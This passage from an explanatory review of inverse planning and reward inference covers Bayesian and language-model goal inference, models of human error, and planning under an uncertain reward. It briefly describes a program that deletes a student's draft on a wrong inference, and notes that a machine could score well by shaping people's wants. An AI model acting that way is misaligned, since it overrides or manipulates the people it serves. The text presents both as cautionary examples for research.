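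In the first experiment, the researchers analysed 18 people's judgements of 16 paths through the gem puzzle. The goals in this puzzle are simple, so the model included only plan and action mistakes. Its correlation with people's average judgements was 0.87, the highest of the models tested. On one path, the agent spent a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and then could not open the second. Both people and the model identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although people could see that the agent would never reach it. The Boltzmann model instead favoured the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

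When the only mistakes were slips of action, the full model did slightly worse than simpler models that allow only for such slips. But when the plan itself was bad, the simpler models fitted much worse. An observer who doesn't know which kind of mistake to expect is therefore better off allowing for both.

The second experiment used Block Words, and its analysis included 27 people. When the agent stacked "paer", people concluded that the goal was "pear" as soon as all four letters were in place, and they remained confident while the agent corrected the order. An observer who assumed the agent made no mistakes would instead look for a goal that "paer" achieves.

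The researchers designed the paths to contain particular mistakes and adjusted each model's settings to fit the judgements. These experiments therefore show that the model can describe how people interpret mistakes, but they don't measure how often people make each kind. More recent work goes beyond grids and step counts. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) asked 60 people which of two block arrangements an agent was building, or which action it would take. Its model, GenEA, correlated with their answers at 0.88, significantly higher than any alternative tested.

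### Goals that nobody listed

The methods so far assume a short list of possible goals, but in real life nobody supplies one. Even in Block Words, 9 to 11 lettered blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words, and checking every word after every move takes a lot of planning computation.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, start from the idea that what an agent has already done brings likely goals to mind. Someone who has boiled a kettle may be making tea, and someone who has stacked "ink" may be spelling "pink". Their extension of SIPS repeats four steps after each action:

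1. Propose a few new goals that would complete what is already there. In Block Words, a simple statistical model of English spelling does this by completing part of a word.
2. Simulate how a planner with each new goal would have behaved from the beginning, and weight the goal by how well this explains all the actions so far.
3. Update the weights of the older goals with the latest action.
4. Resample to keep the collection small, and merge duplicates.

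The weight in step 2 also includes a correction:

weight = P(goal, plans and actions) / Q(goal)

Q is the probability that the proposal step would come up with that goal. Dividing by Q keeps words that come to mind easily from having an unfair advantage.

The filtering matters when the agent stacks "ink" and then puts a "t" on top of the "p". The letters "ink" alone still suggest "pink", but an agent spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the "p", so the planner gives that goal a very low weight.

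Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the combined method with 100 participants, who each watched 8 of 16 scenarios and typed in as many guesses as they liked. The researchers measured similarity as the overlap between two distributions of guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. Guesses from one half of the participants overlapped with those from the other half at 0.44. The combined method scored between 0.33 and 0.36, exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and unfiltered proposals scored between 0.30 and 0.32. These differences are small, but the scenarios designed to separate the methods give stronger evidence. When an action made an obvious guess irrational, people and the combined method were both considerably more accurate than unfiltered proposals.

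The method matched people's judgements best when it used only two particles. With so few, it sometimes kept an early guess even after the evidence favoured another, as people did when the first moves were misleading. Using more particles avoided this error, which would suit an engineer building a helper. A psychologist modelling human judgement would prefer the smaller number because it reproduces the error.

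### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Large language models can suggest goals for almost any situation, such as someone opening a fridge, whereas a spelling model can only complete words. Several recent systems therefore use large language models to generate possible goals, then weigh them using Bayes' rule.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes LAIP, a method in which a language model lists hypotheses about what a person wants. For each hypothesis, the model estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action. LAIP then uses ordinary arithmetic to compute a posterior over the hypotheses from these estimates and the observed action.

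One test resembles the food-truck study. A person walks past an open Chinese restaurant and an open Mexican one, finds the Japanese restaurant closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The language model GPT-4o had written 20 hypotheses, including that the person prefers Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican food. LAIP gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% from GPT-4o when asked for the probabilities directly. If the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, LAIP's probability for the hypothesis dropped to 0.3%.

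In another test, a character named Alice chose four meals, but three of the choices depended on illness or availability. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37% to her true preferences, Thai and Indian food, while the language model alone gave them 5% and mostly inferred that she liked plain food. When a town has only one restaurant, people are about equally likely to eat there whatever food they prefer, so a meal there should barely change the posterior.

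Gelpí and colleagues also had language models do the final calculation. GPT-4o was as accurate as explicit arithmetic, but some smaller models did much worse. On 300 questions about the goals of people searching an apartment, LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% correctly, GPT-4 alone 34.0%, and people 74.0%. The improvement over GPT-4 alone varied widely with the type of question. When the person had just updated a belief, LAIP scored 80.4% and GPT-4 alone scored 2.7%. When the person held a false belief, LAIP scored 46.6%, GPT-4 alone 42.7%, and people 76.7%.

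LAIP's designers decide in advance what kind of mental state to infer. AutoToM, the system Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present in *AutoToM*, also chooses which parts of a person's mind to model. It starts with as few hidden variables as possible and gives the resulting model a score:

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of hidden variables)

If a model's score is too low, AutoToM adds a variable such as a goal or a belief, or looks further back in time. In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge, and she then uses them in a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she thinks the roses are fresh. The first model leaves out what she does with them and gives a probability of 50%, so its score is −0.693 for the uncertainty, measured as entropy, and −0.04 for the variables. This is below the threshold, so AutoToM adds her action and her goal. A florist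 who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so her action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

Across five sets of questions about mental states, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it was built on. Versions with variables chosen by people scored 82.7%. AutoToM scores models by certainty rather than accuracy, so it may stop too early if a poor model gives a confident answer. Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or overlooks a variable that matters.

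Other systems give the language model a different part of the work:

- **Interpreting instructions.** *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes CLIPS, in which a language model scores how likely an ambiguous instruction would be under each possible plan. SIPS-style inference then combines the instruction with the person's actions.
- **Predicting a partner.** The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) builds something with a person whose target it can't see. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do, and the robot compares this with what the person did.
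- **Listing the alternatives.** In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a language model suggests what else a person could have done, then rates each option for desire, risk and effort. An inverse planning model uses these numbers.
- **Writing the agent.** In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes short Python programs that might produce the observed behaviour, and Bayesian inference weighs them. A program can describe a habit, such as always walking the same circuit, without any planning or any stated goal.

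All of these systems can apply Bayes' rule only to the options that the language model supplies. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may also supply stereotypes, which the system would then treat as serious hypotheses.

### Language models that write the whole model

A language model's estimate of how likely an action is can be wrong in ways that are hard to trace. Instead, the model can write down the rules of the situation and a planner can compute the likelihoods. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins et al., 2023) does this with written descriptions of an obstacle course. Its successor LIRAS, introduced in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong et al., 2025), also takes pictures as input.

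LIRAS uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small model that can process images, to turn the instructions into code for the possible actions and their effects. The same model then specifies what the agent might want or believe, and reads each picture square by square. An extension of SIPS then infers the agent's goals, beliefs, preferences or costs.

The table gives correlations with people's average judgements. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same pictures and instructions and reasoned step by step without a planner.

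| What people judged | LIRAS | o3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Astronaut collecting packages: rewards | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Astronaut collecting packages: costs of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Gem puzzle: one key per door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gem puzzle: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
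| Gem puzzle: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Gem puzzle: key and door differ in colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Gem puzzle: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

LIRAS's scores varied little, while o3 matched or slightly beat it on four of the nine and fell far behind on four others. On the gem puzzles, agreement between two halves of the participants was between 0.73 and 0.80, so no model is likely to score much higher than LIRAS did.

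A single sentence saying that keys are reusable can change an inference. On one map, the agent walked past some nearby blue keys towards a more distant one. If each key opens only one door, this suggests that the agent's goal is gem B. If keys are reusable, the distant key also opens the way to gem A, and people rated A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's answer changed in the same way, while the language models still rated B more likely.

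Ying and colleagues also gave Gemini the code it had written and asked it to answer the questions without the planner. With the code, Gemini did little better overall than with the pictures alone, so most of LIRAS's advantage came from the Bayesian planning rather than from having the rules written out. LIRAS still needs someone to state those rules fully, for instance that agents can't walk through buildings. It works only on grids. It also generates code repeatedly until a version runs, but code that runs may still describe the wrong situation.

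### Language models reasoning on their own

A stronger language model might infer goals without the planner. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave four models some of an agent's actions and a list of possible goals, and asked which goals were most likely. The tasks came from four standard planning problems, including block stacking and package delivery.

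For comparison, they used a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. For example, unlocking the only door to a room is a landmark for fetching anything inside. The method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that appear among the observed actions, so it doesn't need to plan again after each observation. The table shows how often the true goal was among the top-ranked answers.

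| Share of the plan observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B's early lead overstates how useful its guesses were, because it named 4.9 goals on average at that stage, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method, and a helper can't act on five goals at once. With the full plan, it named about as few goals as the landmark method and was nearly as accurate. GPT-4o did no better when it saw more of the plan, which suggests that it relied on how plausible each goal seemed in general. Qwen often returned an empty or unusable answer.

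Gusmão and colleagues attribute the differences to how well each model combines evidence. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for the scores before the explanation. GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem and GPT-5.4 only about 1,200, so GPT-OSS-20B probably did far more reasoning before answering. The researchers leave open whether models like GPT-4o would combine evidence better if they reasoned before giving the scores. They also didn't test any system that combines a language model with inverse planning, and stronger language models have appeared since, so it is unclear how much these newer models would still gain from a Bayesian planner.

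## Choosing a model of human error

Suppose the walker's grass penalty is 2, but they cross the grass on every walk because they have never noticed the dirt path to the gate. The observer assumes that the walker knows both routes and is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, and initially considers penalties of 0.5 and 2 equally likely. The observer's probability for the true penalty of 2 falls to 0.14 after one walk and 0.004 after three. More data makes the error worse because the observer interprets each crossing as another choice of the grass over the dirt path.

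An observer who suspected ignorance would do better. But people also misjudge risks, give in to temptation and forget things, and nobody has a complete list of such errors. One natural idea is to infer both the errors and the reward from the behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's reward function R and their planner p. In their model, the planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

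Their observer has the best data possible, since it knows exactly what the person would do in every state. Every reward function still fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Three pairs of this degenerate kind are available for any policy at all:

| Planner | Reward function | Resulting description of the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing, and crosses the grass anyway |
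| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the person takes in each state, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do at every step |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the person takes in each state, 0 for any other | Hates every step, and always picks the worst one |

If a sensible pair of planner and reward function fits a person's behaviour, reversing both gives another pair that fits, because someone who tries to maximise R and someone who tries to minimise −R do the same things in every situation.

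Watching people in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity caused by shaping, but not necessarily the ambiguity caused by not knowing the planner, because a single planner can produce the observed policy in every environment. A machine that made no assumptions about the planner could also do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the machine follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

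### Why simplicity is not enough

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. A standard measure of an explanation's complexity, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that this preference fails has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, and the instruction to do so is short. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
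2. A short program can also build each degenerate pair from the policy, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

Here c is a small constant. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so its complexity is also close to that of the original.

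Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair, which matches people's own judgements about what someone wants and where they go wrong, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason is that the sensible pair has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, so a sensible pair contains information about whoever is judging as well as the person's behaviour.

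The observer needs a normative assumption, an assumption about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot supply. One example is that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the reversed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind, because people regularly infer each other's wants and often agree about them.

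### How far the impossibility result reaches

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair, making that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that short programs can carry out the operations in their argument, such as reversing a reward. They acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open question.

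Even in a reasonable language, a small difference in length can matter, because a common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the two minus signs took 10 bits, the original pair would be about 1,000 times as probable as the reversed one, but the theorem doesn't establish which of the two is shorter. If the conjecture is right, the same prior would favour the degenerate pairs over the sensible one by a far larger factor.

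The result also assumes that the observer knows nothing about the planner except what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where this matters. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to call. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the variable names mean what they appear to mean. If Alice is human, they would have to work out what the signals in her brain represent.

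In practice, every observer assumes something about the planner, but theorists have reached quite different conclusions about how accurate that assumption has to be.

### Small errors in the model

Skalse and Abate compare the behavioural model that the observer assumes, f, with the one that actually produces the person's behaviour, g. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

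1. Whenever f produces the same policy from a reward R₁ as g does from R₂, the two rewards are at most ε apart.
2. Whenever f produces the same policy from two rewards, those rewards are also at most ε apart, so the observer does well when the model is right.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce, so the observer never sees behaviour that the model rules out.
4. f and g are different.

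They measure the distance with a STARC metric, on which two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, they prove that the observer can tolerate an error only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. A walker who doesn't know about the dirt path fails this test because they behave like someone who strongly prefers grass.

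Skalse and Abate then prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the two standard ones, can guarantee a small error in the reward when its predictions are only nearly right in every state. The simplest cases involve people who are nearly indifferent. If dirt is better than grass by 0.01, a Boltzmann walker takes it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worse by 0.01, 49.75%. A small mistake about the walker's policy can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Such a walker loses little by taking either route, but the two rewards count as opposites because the metric ignores scale. Excluding rewards close to zero doesn't remove the problem, because shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour.

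Two further theorems show that the standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the observer has either the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer a reward in which leftover shaping, as in the stream example, outweighs everything the person cares about. This mistake is easy to make because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

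A wrong β, on the other hand, does no harm with ideal data if the observer is free to rescale all the weights. But on the walker's map the step weight is fixed at −1, so the estimated grass penalty depends on β. If the walker crosses the grass on one walk in four, the estimate is 1.55 when β is 1 and 1.27 when β is 2.

These theorems all cover the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break robustness. Skalse and Abate point out that a model could still be robust on a smaller set of likely rewards, such as simple ones. An observer who relied on this would need a good reason to think the true reward was in that set.

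### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour almost exactly matches the observer's model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. This construction is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour only at the precise actions in the demonstrations, so that someone who often steers at 10.00 degrees would hardly ever steer at 10.01.

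Their main theorem excludes such people by requiring strong log-concavity. Roughly, as one reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If both the person and the observer's model meet this condition, the average error in the inferred parameters θ̃ has a limit:

E ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × E[ KL(person's policy ‖ model's policy) ]

θ\* denotes the true parameters, and c measures how strongly log-concave the policies are. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving this divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error.

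Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small grids, where the simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about the near future. They also tested it in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft on to a landing pad whose position the observer must infer. Ten people played, and many crashed before moving far enough sideways because they failed to allow for gravity. The researchers cloned a policy from all the recordings and treated it as the true human policy. As they changed the observer's model of the player from near-optimal towards this clone, the error in the inferred position shrank steadily, with no sudden failures.

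This evidence is encouraging but limited. The best model in the test was the clone itself, so it was correct by construction, and the observer had only one number to infer. Skalse and Abate also object that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of how differently two rewards rank policies. Those objections matter less when the reward has a few well-chosen features with fixed scales. But the theorem's condition can fail in ordinary cases. The walker who doesn't know about the dirt path crosses the grass whatever the penalty is, so their behaviour doesn't vary with the reward and the theorem doesn't apply.

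### Modelling particular biases

If an observer knows which mistakes a person makes, they can put those mistakes into the planner. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, do this by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γV(s′))

| Bias | Change to the equation |
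|---|---|
| Random error | A Boltzmann average over actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes become even more likely in P |
| Optimism | Good outcomes become more likely in P |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains in r |
| Attention to peaks | The highest reward along the way replaces the sum |
| Short-sightedness | The discount factor γ falls, or planning stops after a few steps |

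*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) combined two kinds of error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away is worth 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only $55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so at that distance the person would rather wait for the $110.

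Some people foresee such reversals in themselves and others don't. In the paper's example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and gives in when she gets close. Beth has similar preferences but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route. The program jointly infers a person's preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting and whether they foresee temptation. When someone ate donuts on two occasions and took the long way to the café on a third, it gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as an error.

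Of 50 human judges who saw the same three episodes, 54% thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues take this as support, but the judges were almost evenly split. The researchers themselves call for a better standard than agreement with human judges.

Modelling the wrong bias can be as bad as modelling none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who allows two weeks for a paper, works late into the night and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

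### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They simulated six people moving around a grid: an optimal planner, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and one person overconfident and one underconfident about where each move would lead. They also made a noisy version of each. The learned planner was a neural network built to imitate step-by-step planning.

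In one version of the method, the network first learned from 7,000 tasks in which the person's reward was known. The program then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour in 1,000 other tasks. In the other version, no rewards were known, so the network began by imitating an optimal planner, and the program then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. The table shows the average reward that a machine could earn by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

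| Method | Without random errors | With random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal person | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assuming a Boltzmann-rational person | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learned without known rewards, from an optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network, learned without known rewards or an optimal start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
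| Exact planner, assuming an optimal person | 96 | 48 | 72 |

The fifth method failed as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. It predicted behaviour best, getting 72% of an optimal person's actions right on new maps, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner, but the rewards it inferred were nearly useless. Starting from an optimal planner is a normative assumption, and in this test it raised the score of the inferred rewards from 3% to 86%.

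Shah and colleagues concluded that learning people's biases did not make up for the network's inaccuracy. This is true for people who made no random errors, because the exact planner did better than any network even when it ignored their biases. But the exact planner did far worse with noisy people, so the learned planners did better overall across the full range of demonstrators.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do without the planner in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They train a network to infer the reward of any given state directly from recorded behaviour, using tasks in which the reward is known. They prove that with enough data, no method can do better on average, provided people behave the same way in training and in use. The behaviour can be something other than an attempt at the task, such as a gesture towards an object. On Shah and colleagues' test the method came close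 to the best possible score, and on simulated robot tasks it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

Both approaches need tasks in which somebody already knows what the person wants. A researcher can tell people to reach a marked square, pay them for reaching it, and assume that this was their goal. Chan and colleagues point out that studying wants nobody can assign is circular, because the experimenter has to infer them from behaviour or self-reports, and a wrong theory of people's errors would corrupt the data meant to correct it.

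### Options the person never considered

The walker who doesn't know about the dirt path is mistaken about which options were available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

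Freedman and colleagues simulated people on small maps with lava and a goal, varying which routes the person considered and which ones the robot assumed they had considered. Mismatches between the two often made no difference, and the median loss was 0 for every kind of mismatch. The researchers also proved that the average loss is 0 if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the one the robot assumes. This is because swapping the two sets turns any harmful error into an equally helpful one.

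The worst losses came when the person had missed the best option and the person and the robot each had options the other lacked. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst in the robot's set according to the true reward, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. An ordinary misunderstanding can also cause losses. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal", but the robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. It therefore interpreted their long walk through lava as a rejection of that route, and planned much worse than it would have with the right set of options.

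In the walker example, the observer can account for ignorance by assuming an even chance that the walker doesn't know about the dirt path. After one crossing, the probability of the higher penalty is then 0.39 instead of 0.14. It is 0.42 after three crossings and rises towards 0.5 with more, because ignorance becomes the best explanation for someone who never takes the dirt path. The extra data no longer misleads the observer, but it doesn't reveal the penalty either. To learn the penalty, the observer would have to show the walker the path and see what they do next.

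### What known errors reveal

An error can be useful if the observer understands it. Random slips show how much worse the alternatives are, and Chan and colleagues found that many systematic biases are informative too. They simulated people in small random worlds with 64 possible rewards and gave the observer the correct model of each person. For every bias except loss aversion, there was some strength at which the observer learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

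They found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed, so the observer learned almost nothing about which of the four possible rewards the driver had. Drivers who planned only 3 or 5 steps ahead merged if speed mattered little to them, but swerved off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. The observer could therefore infer much more from the worse drivers.

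The benefit depends on having the right model. When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a small reward nearby because they didn't plan far enough ahead to reach the large one, and the observer concluded that the two were worth about the same. But an approximate model was often good enough. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually still beat the Boltzmann assumption, as did a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

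All of these people were simulated, and each had one bias that never changed. Real people have several at once, which may interact.

### Recent models and real decisions

Work from 2025 and 2026 adds to the kinds of error that a model can include. For example, *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behaviour by imperfect memory. Its model assumes that the person understands how the world works, and its account of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning a task, whereas earlier methods for imperfect people assumed a fixed policy.

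*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests whether an ordinary reward can make up for a bias missing from the model. Its simulated driver can attend to only part of the road. The researchers fitted a standard model to the driver's behaviour, adjusting its rewards, discounting and two kinds of random error. The best-fitting model was much noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination. An observer can tell from such a poor fit that something is wrong, but not in the case of the walker who doesn't know about the path, because a low grass penalty explains the walker's behaviour very well.

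Real records may also leave out things that the person could see. A doctor might change a treatment because a patient looks pale, when the record contains only blood pressure and test results. An observer who has only the record could mistake the doctor's response to the patient's colour for a preference or an error. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much such information may be missing. They applied it to simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and real treatment decisions in intensive care. Hospital records don't include the doctors' true reward functions, so testing the method on them can reveal gaps in the data but can't confirm that an inferred reward is right.

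### Whether people have a fixed reward function

There are reasons to doubt that a person has one reward function and makes errors in pursuing it, as every remedy so far assumes. Someone who would wait a day for an extra $10 next month, but not today, can't be maximising a fixed reward with a constant discount factor, because they would then make the same choice on both dates. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which the order of survey questions changed what people said about their values. In another study, people who heard an argument about which choice was rational sometimes changed their minds.

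One reply is that a reward function can depend on anything the state includes. If the state contains the person's whole history, the reward can depend on the date or on which question came first. This keeps the mathematics consistent but makes it uninformative, because a separate reward for every history can fit any behaviour. It would also lead a machine to treat an effect of question order as something the person wants.

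Evans and colleagues in effect take a different approach, keeping the reward fixed and attributing the choice to an error in planning. The person's real preference is then the one without discounting, and taking the $100 today is a lapse. This seems right for someone who smokes every day and wishes they could stop, but less obviously so for someone who plans to skip dessert and then enjoys one with friends. The behaviour is the same whether the observer sides with the earlier plan or the later choice, so choosing between them requires a normative assumption.

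A third reply treats biases as the best a person could do with limited time and memory, perhaps in the conditions in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could in theory supply useful assumptions about planners, but object that it seems extremely hard to carry out and that it requires human goals to roughly match what evolution optimises for, which they do not.

The disagreement matters in practice when a machine can influence the person it is learning from. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, one planner-reward pair describes a rational person who now wants the product. Another describes a person whose wants have not changed but whose judgement the advertisement has overridden. Both predict the purchase. A machine that accepts the first description can do well by giving people wants that are easy to satisfy.

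How much this matters depends on the task. A fixed grass penalty may describe a walker's choices well for years, and an observer can test it by checking whether it predicts the walker's route on different days, in different company and after differently worded questions. If the penalty needed to fit the walker's choices keeps changing, the observer has to decide which occasions count as evidence of what the walker wants.

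## Acting on an uncertain reward

Even with good data and a sensible model of human error, an observer may find that several rewards fit, and a machine often has to act before anyone knows which is right. Suppose the robot from the lava example reaches a new map, where a 3-step path crosses one lava cell and a path that avoids lava takes 6 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1. The robot considers lava weights of 0 and −4 equally likely, because the designer's written reward gave no evidence about lava.

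| Path | Total if lava is 0 | Total if lava is −4 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across lava | −3 | −7 | −5 | −7 |
| Safe | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises its average reward crosses the lava, while one that maximises its worst-case reward goes round it. As with Ratner and colleagues' combined rewards, maximising the average reward amounts to planning with the average weights, which here means a lava weight of −2. The first robot therefore acts just as it would if it were certain of that weight.

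Averaging is still the right rule when the odds are right, the robot has no way to learn more, and the reward already reflects how much worse a disaster is than a delay. On this map the odds are only the prior, and the robot may be able to ask the designer. If the designer answers truthfully, the robot takes the short path for −3 or the safe one for −6, an average of −4.5. That is 0.5 better than crossing without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the reward by less than half a step does.

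Planning for the worst case can also make the robot miss a better outcome, because the designer might like the unfamiliar cells. If a weight of +4 is possible too, the short path could be worth +1, which is 7 more than the safe path. The short path's worst case is still −7, so the cautious robot takes the safe path and may give up those 7 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be the better remedy.

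### Planning for the worst case

The robots in the Lavaland experiments planned with a sample of rewards from the posterior. The appendix to the 2017 paper describes two ways to do this. The robot can find the worst sampled reward for each whole trajectory, or the worst one for each step separately:

per trajectory: maximise over ξ the lowest value of w · f_ξ

per step: maximise over ξ the sum over steps of the lowest value of w · f_s

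Here f_ξ is the list of feature counts for the trajectory ξ, f_s is the list of features of one state s along it, and each minimum runs over the sampled weights w. Suppose a map has both lava and ice, and each step adds −1 to the total. One sampled reward gives lava −4 and ice 0, and the other gives lava 0 and ice −4. A 3-step path crosses one cell of each. Taking the minimum per trajectory gives a total of −7, because neither reward penalises both cells. Taking it per step gives −11, because the first reward gives the minimum on the lava and the second gives it on the ice. If the safe path takes 8 steps, the robot crosses the lava and ice under the per-trajectory rule and goes round them under the per-step rule.

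Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the per-step and per-trajectory rules before their main experiment and found that the per-step rule, which is more pessimistic, was much more robust. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of rewards. One sampled reward with a low lava weight is enough to make the per-step rule avoid lava, whereas the per-trajectory rule needs a single sampled reward that is low for every dangerous terrain.

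Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose a robot must choose between a lava route and an ice route:

| Route | First sampled reward | Second sampled reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | −4 | 0 | −4 |
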